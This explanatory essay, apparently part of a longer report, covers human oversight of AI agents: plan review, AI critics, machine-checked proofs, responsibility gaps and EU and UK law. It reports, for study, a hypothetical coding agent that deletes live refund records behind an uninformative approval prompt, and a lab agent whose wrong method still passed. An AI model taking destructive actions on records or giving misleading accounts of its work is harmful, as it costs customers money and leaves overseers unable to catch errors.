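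Reviewing a plan before the agent starts can prevent wasted work, but many decisions come up only later. Users of Magentic-UI could edit its plan, but the plan for the aquarium task didn't show that ticket prices depend on where the visitor lives. The agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and only two of the 12 people noticed. An agent should also report the choices it made along the way and any departures from the plan. People may not read the plan, either. Of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, five went to the draft first and three used the plan only for reference.

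Reversible actions give the reviewer more time. A bank could hold each refusal letter for a day before sending it, and a coding agent could work on a copy of the program. Magentic-UI asks for approval before irreversible actions. But a delay helps only if someone uses it to look for mistakes.

Tests work best when someone other than the agent writes them. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent's code ignored refunds when it calculated a member's total. An agent that omits refunds from its code will probably omit them from its tests too, and the tests will pass. A person who writes tests from the requirements, before seeing the code, has a separate chance to think of refunds. This is also a practical way to commit to an answer before seeing the agent's, because the person only has to decide what a correct result would be. In the experiment, people who tested for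 a specific risk did much better than those who checked without one in mind.

### AI critics

Another AI system can search for errors, which a person can then confirm. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code, using programs that people had inserted bugs into. The critic found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

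It is usually easier to judge whether one step is wrong than to find the wrong step in a long argument. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system called OSVerify. An AI model searches a mathematical proof for errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller parts. A second stage checks whether each reported error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. If it confirms such an error, OSVerify rejects the proof. Experts review the remaining proofs.

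Valid proofs of hard problems are rare, so the researchers required OSVerify to reject no more than 5% of them. On a set of research-level problems, it rejected 58% of the flawed proofs, compared with 36% when the same model judged each whole proof 16 times and took a vote. If 50 of 1,000 proofs were valid, experts would have to read about 450 proofs with OSVerify, or about 660 with voting, to find 48 of the valid ones.

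Across all tests, OSVerify reduced the number of flawed proofs that reached people by 46% on average compared with voting, and by 57% after extra training for the second stage. The researchers set the cut-offs using the same proofs they measured the results on, so the reductions may be smaller on new proofs.

When run with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main results still held once they were corrected. Measuring how much expert time this saves would also require counting the false alarms that the experts had to dismiss.

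In the benchmark tests, a model confirmed the critic's objections, so those results don't show how well people judge them. A trial could give two groups of reviewers the same flawed work, show one group a critic's list that includes some false objections, and count the errors each group fixes and the correct work each group spoils. It should also include flawed work in which the critic finds nothing. OSVerify passed 42% of the flawed proofs on the research-level problems, and a clean report might reassure people as the green ticks did.

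### Errors that author and critic share

A critic adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10% of its tasks. A critic that misses 20% of those errors leaves 2% of tasks with an error. But if the critic misreads instructions the same way the agent does and misses 80% of the errors, 8% of tasks still have one.

Having the same model review work repeatedly helps only up to a point. When Nie and colleagues had a model judge the same proofs up to 64 times, it rejected more of the flawed proofs at first, but the improvement then levelled off. Adding a model from a different company may not be enough either. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of review with models from Anthropic and OpenAI missed a mistake in an early proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. OSVerify later found it.

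Changing the question put to the reviewing model can help even if the model stays the same. In the benchmark tests, OSVerify used one model both to find errors and to confirm them, and still did better than repeated votes on the whole proof. Separate evidence should help too. A critic that reads a restaurant's original bank statements can catch a mistake that it couldn't catch from the loan system's summary. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions.

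Human reviewers can also lose their independence if they read the critic's list first and check only the items on it. They might avoid this by writing down their own concerns before opening the list, but forcing designs have had mixed results, which is a reason to test the idea before relying on it.

### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, software can check every step of an argument without anyone having to judge whether it is convincing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and OpenAI each released in November 2026 an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps.

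The theorem is about two ways to combine the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant of a large table can be calculated efficiently using additions and multiplications. The new proofs establish that no such method exists for the permanent over ordinary numbers, because the number of operations required grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

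People still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions match what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. If someone had accidentally left multiplication out of the permitted operations, Lean would accept a trivial proof, since additions alone can't produce *ad* + *bc*. Reviewers also have to check the number system, because in one where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. Finally, they have to look for extra assumptions, which Lean can list. But they can leave the steps of the proof to the software.

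Nie and colleagues note that it still takes a lot of work to put research proofs into a form that software can check. Most other work has a more basic problem: nobody has stated exactly what a correct result would be. Mathematicians, by contrast, had agreed on the definitions of VP and VNP long before anyone had a proof. A billing program could have a formal requirement that each total equals the charges minus the refunds, but someone has to think of refunds. If the requirement mentions only charges, software could prove that the program meets it even though the program overcharges customers who are owed refunds.

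For a loan decision, the bank would need a formula for deciding which businesses deserve credit. The answer depends on future sales, local facts that may not be in the file, and how the bank weighs bad debts against lost opportunities. Sometimes people don't know exactly what they want until they see a result. In the first Microsoft study, several participants changed their goals partway through a task, and one who had asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site decided that five of the six were "probably good enough".

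Some parts of a hard-to-check task can still have exact requirements. A company migrating its billing program could require the new version to produce the same bill as the old one for every past order, and use software to compare the bills. Reviewers could then spend their time on the bills that differ and on kinds of orders that the old records don't contain.

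## Who is responsible when a person and an AI system act together?

Even a well-designed review will sometimes miss an error, and someone then has to explain it and make up for it. Suppose a coding agent moves a company's billing program to a new library in 200 steps. At step 60 it mistakes refund records for duplicates, because each one matches an earlier charge, and writes a script that removes them. It asks for approval only once, at step 140, to "update the billing database", and a programmer clicks "allow". The new program then bills 3,000 customers for goods they had returned.

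Several people may be responsible for this, in different senses. Causal responsibility depends on whose acts made a difference. Here those include the programmer's click, the manager's decision to give the agent access to the live database, and the design of a prompt that left out the refunds. The agent is a cause too, as a faulty brake can be. Moral responsibility concerns who should explain the harm, apologise or accept blame, and most accounts of it require some knowledge and control. Legal responsibility depends on a country's laws, which may make a company pay for harm that nobody in it could have foreseen.

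The duty to oversee is also different from liability for harm. The duty applies before anything goes wrong, so a company can breach it by assigning a reviewer who has no time to review, even if the agent makes no mistakes. Liability arises after harm occurs, and a company may owe its customers money even if its programmer did everything the duty required.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. Matthias starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible because they knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning while in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns which ground is easy to cross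 and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to do that, and the programmer wrote a sound learning method but couldn't know what the vehicle would learn on Mars.

Matthias also rejects the remedy of having an expert check each decision. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. He thinks supervision also fails when a machine has better information than its operator or works too fast to follow. He also thinks society won't give up such machines.

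Matthias's argument works best for specific errors. Nobody at the billing company could have predicted that the agent would misread refunds at step 60. But if each step carries an independent 1% risk, the company could have predicted an 87% chance of at least one mistake in 200 steps. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will work. His argument may protect the company from blame for the specific mistake, but people are often responsible for taking a known risk, and this company took one with live records. Matthias makes a similar concession in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without a proper warning.

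Twenty years later, Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, denied that there is a gap and argued that too many people are responsible. In his view, a person is morally answerable for harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver owes the parents an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he took care and could not have prevented it.

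Kiener applies the same reasoning to a self-driving car. Carol, an engineer, wrote software that speeds up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car crashes only because both problems occur at once. Kiener thinks that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others share it. In the billing case, the programmer, the manager and the agent's developers would all owe the customers an explanation.

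This refutes Matthias less fully than it seems to. Kiener separates answerability from blame and liability, so he can be right even if nobody deserves blame for the error, and the absence of blame was Matthias's main point. Kiener also acknowledges that most philosophers don't recognise answerability without fault as real moral responsibility. And if ten people each tell customers that they took reasonable care, the customers may still not know who will correct their bills.

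A third view is that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, is concerned with choices where every option sacrifices something important, such as which of two patients gets the last hospital bed. Leaving such a choice to a machine could spare people a heavy burden, provided they accept that no one is fully responsible for the result. However, the patient who doesn't get the bed may still want someone to explain why. The argument also doesn't apply to the billing error, which was an ordinary mistake in a task with a right answer.

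### The person nearest to the failure

After an accident, the public is often quick to find someone to blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this tends to be the nearest operator, even if that person had little control over what the system did. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

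At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident.

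Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. News reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already started replacing that type of sensor because of icing, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The controls also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. Under certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by definition this one had not failed, and only the pilots were left to blame.

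The operators in both cases made serious mistakes, which Elish doesn't deny, but she argues that they received more blame than their share of the control justified. This is hard to prove because it requires judging how much control they had. She accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover, though she thinks the design of the system and their lack of practice in manual flying made that information much harder to use.

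In a more recent case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her, and the car's own emergency braking was off because Uber's system was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Soon after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

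Not every accident follows this pattern. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and people blamed its software and manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had months to look into it before the story became public. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident. She studied press coverage and public perceptions, mostly in the United States, not court rulings. Some evidence also counts against a general tendency to blame the nearest person. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a theoretical paper on groups of people and AI agents, cites a study in which laypeople spread responsibility across the people and AI systems involved.

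In the billing case, the log shows one approval under the programmer's name. It probably doesn't record the manager's decision to skip a backup or the designer's decision to keep the prompt short, so an investigator who starts from the log will find the programmer first.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have demanded that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but for years nobody had worked out what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give two conditions for such control, which they intend to apply to other automated systems too. Like Baum and Laux, they argue that having a person in the loop is not enough.

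- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that matter to them, so that it would act differently if these were different.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also to understand that others may hold them responsible for it.

Good results don't prove that a system meets the tracking condition. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seemed to do it perfectly. But it relied on the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

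The billing agent did not meet this condition at step 60. It treated refunds the same way as true duplicates, so it was not tracking the company's reason for keeping accurate bills. The approval at step 140 could have corrected this, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to the whole decision-making system, which includes its operators. If the prompt had listed the records that the script would remove, and the programmer had refused, the person and the agent together would have tracked that reason. One approval in 200 steps can therefore be enough if the prompt comes at the right moment and shows the right facts, while approving every step would not be enough if the prompts were uninformative.

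The agent may fail the tracing condition even though everyone involved is competent. Suppose its developers know that it sometimes merges records wrongly but expect customers to check. The programmer expects to answer for the result but thinks the agent is more reliable than it is. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it, and they accept that it leaves a real responsibility gap. Their remedy is to train people and arrange the work so that someone has both.

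A person can also be responsible because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, if the manager knew about the agent's weakness and gave it access to the live database to save a day, the manager bears responsibility despite never having seen step 140. The programmer also had an earlier duty to check whether the prompts would show enough information to judge them, and the designers had a duty to make that easy to check.

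The two conditions don't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control over it, as does a company that deliberately uses an agent to eliminate refunds. The conditions also don't settle whose reasons count or how reliable the tracking must be, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave to the context.

For long tasks, Baum, Kiener and colleagues also distinguish between reasons close to an action and more distant ones, such as plans and values (*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, 2026). An agent can perfectly follow an immediate instruction, such as removing duplicates, and still defeat the purpose of the work. Their own example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. She can't approve every reply, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she might learn too late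 that the agent had revealed unpublished results.

Their remedy is anticipatory oversight, in which she writes down rules, values and conditions for escalation, and revises them after reading the agent's logs. For the billing program, one rule might be that the agent must stop and ask before it reduces the number of financial records. It would have stopped at step 60. But someone has to think of the rule first, so Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways the arrangement can break down:

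| Where it breaks down | In the billing case |
|---|---|
| Specification | The company never wrote a rule about financial records |
| Translation | It wrote one, but whoever set up the agent left it out or worded it badly |
| Compliance | The agent had the rule and broke it |
| Inspection | The log showed the missing refunds and nobody read it |

Where to look for the person responsible depends on the failure. One view, in line with Kiener's earlier argument, is that whoever sets the rules remains answerable for the outcome even when they are not at fault.

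### Builders, deployers and users

Passi and Singh wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, July 2026) partly to keep users of agents from becoming moral crumple zones. They did their fieldwork at a biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks.

In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to be typical, so the figures fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The scientists noticed the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer, which their lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

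Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher warned that some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible. His first check was a simple plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. That plot can reveal some serious errors, but a one-frame shift could easily go unnoticed.

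The scientists also disagreed about how much to tell the agent beforehand. It had to guess the method if the instructions were sparse, but writing very detailed instructions meant the scientists had done much of the work themselves, so a success showed less about what the agent could do.

These were experts whose job was to look for an agent's mistakes, so most workplaces will probably find fewer. Passi and Singh conclude that users can't carry the burden alone, and they divide the duties like this:

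| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Builders, who make the agent | Let users trace each part of a result to the steps behind it; provide clear controls and explain their effects; show what a particular user needs for a particular task |
| Deployers, who bring it into the workplace | Secure access to incident records and independent review before adopting the agent; decide who can halt it, revoke its access or demand a rerun; provide time, training and staff |
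| Users | Apply their knowledge of the work to set limits, notice problems and step in, with the support of the other two |

Dividing responsibility between the builder and the deployer is sensible, but a single laboratory can't show that it reduces harm. It also leaves open how to settle a dispute where the builder says the deployer ignored the controls and the deployer says nobody could understand them.

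### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the first two of these groups. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The provider, roughly the builder, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

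Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to be in proportion to a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. It doesn't mention complexity, though a complex task may raise the risks. The Act also decides which systems are high-risk mainly by their purpose. Moving a billing program to a new library is not on the list of high-risk uses, however many files it involves, while a simple formula that scores one person for a loan may be. The entry on credit refers to natural persons, so a bank's system probably counts if a restaurant owner borrows in their own name, but may not if the restaurant is a company.

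Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank therefore can't meet this duty by naming a loan officer who has no time to read the files. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk.

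The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Articles 14 and 26 also don't settle who compensates a person harmed by a system. That depends mostly on national law and contracts. Under a separate EU directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, makers of defective software may have to compensate people for injuries and some kinds of damage without proof of fault. A maker can be liable even if the person overseeing the system also did a poor job.

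Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, already restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but that person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it supplied scores but lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without protection, because the lender couldn't explain the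 score and the agency would say that it had decided nothing. The ruling moves responsibility back towards the organisation that shaped the outcome, though courts still have to work out how heavily a lender must rely on the score for the rule to apply.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the country's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far profiling determined the result. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, but people affected by a significant one must be able to learn about it, comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The limits are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

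The Act doesn't define "meaningful" in detail, though ministers can make regulations about it. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has advised in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would almost certainly fail that test. It is harder to say whether a loan officer would pass if she reads every draft but sees only the evidence that the system selected.

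### Responsibility and the power to prevent harm

Most of these sources agree that responsibility should go with the power to prevent harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) turns this into a test: before an incident, a company can check whether the person has the authority, information, tools and time to stop the harm. If any of these is missing, blame will fall on whoever is closest. The programmer in the billing case had the authority to refuse, but the prompt didn't mention the refunds. The company should have either supplied that information or made someone else responsible for the records.

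When nobody has that power, Matthias concludes that nobody is responsible. But Kiener thinks that people who helped to cause the harm still owe an explanation, whether or not they could have prevented it. Lawmakers sometimes make a company pay regardless of fault, because the victim needs compensation and the company can insure itself or build a safer product.

It is also harder to tell who has the power to prevent harm when agents from different organisations deal with each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three situations: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. If the billing agent sends its records to a bank's agent, the company can stop its own agent but not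 the bank's. Reid and colleagues find that some risks fall to no existing organisation, so a government may have to create the power to prevent those harms before it can hold anyone responsible for them.

Tying responsibility only to power at the moment of failure also creates a bad incentive, because a company could escape responsibility by giving its agent so much freedom that nobody could intervene in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition removes that excuse, because someone chose to give the agent that freedom and could have found out beforehand what it might do.
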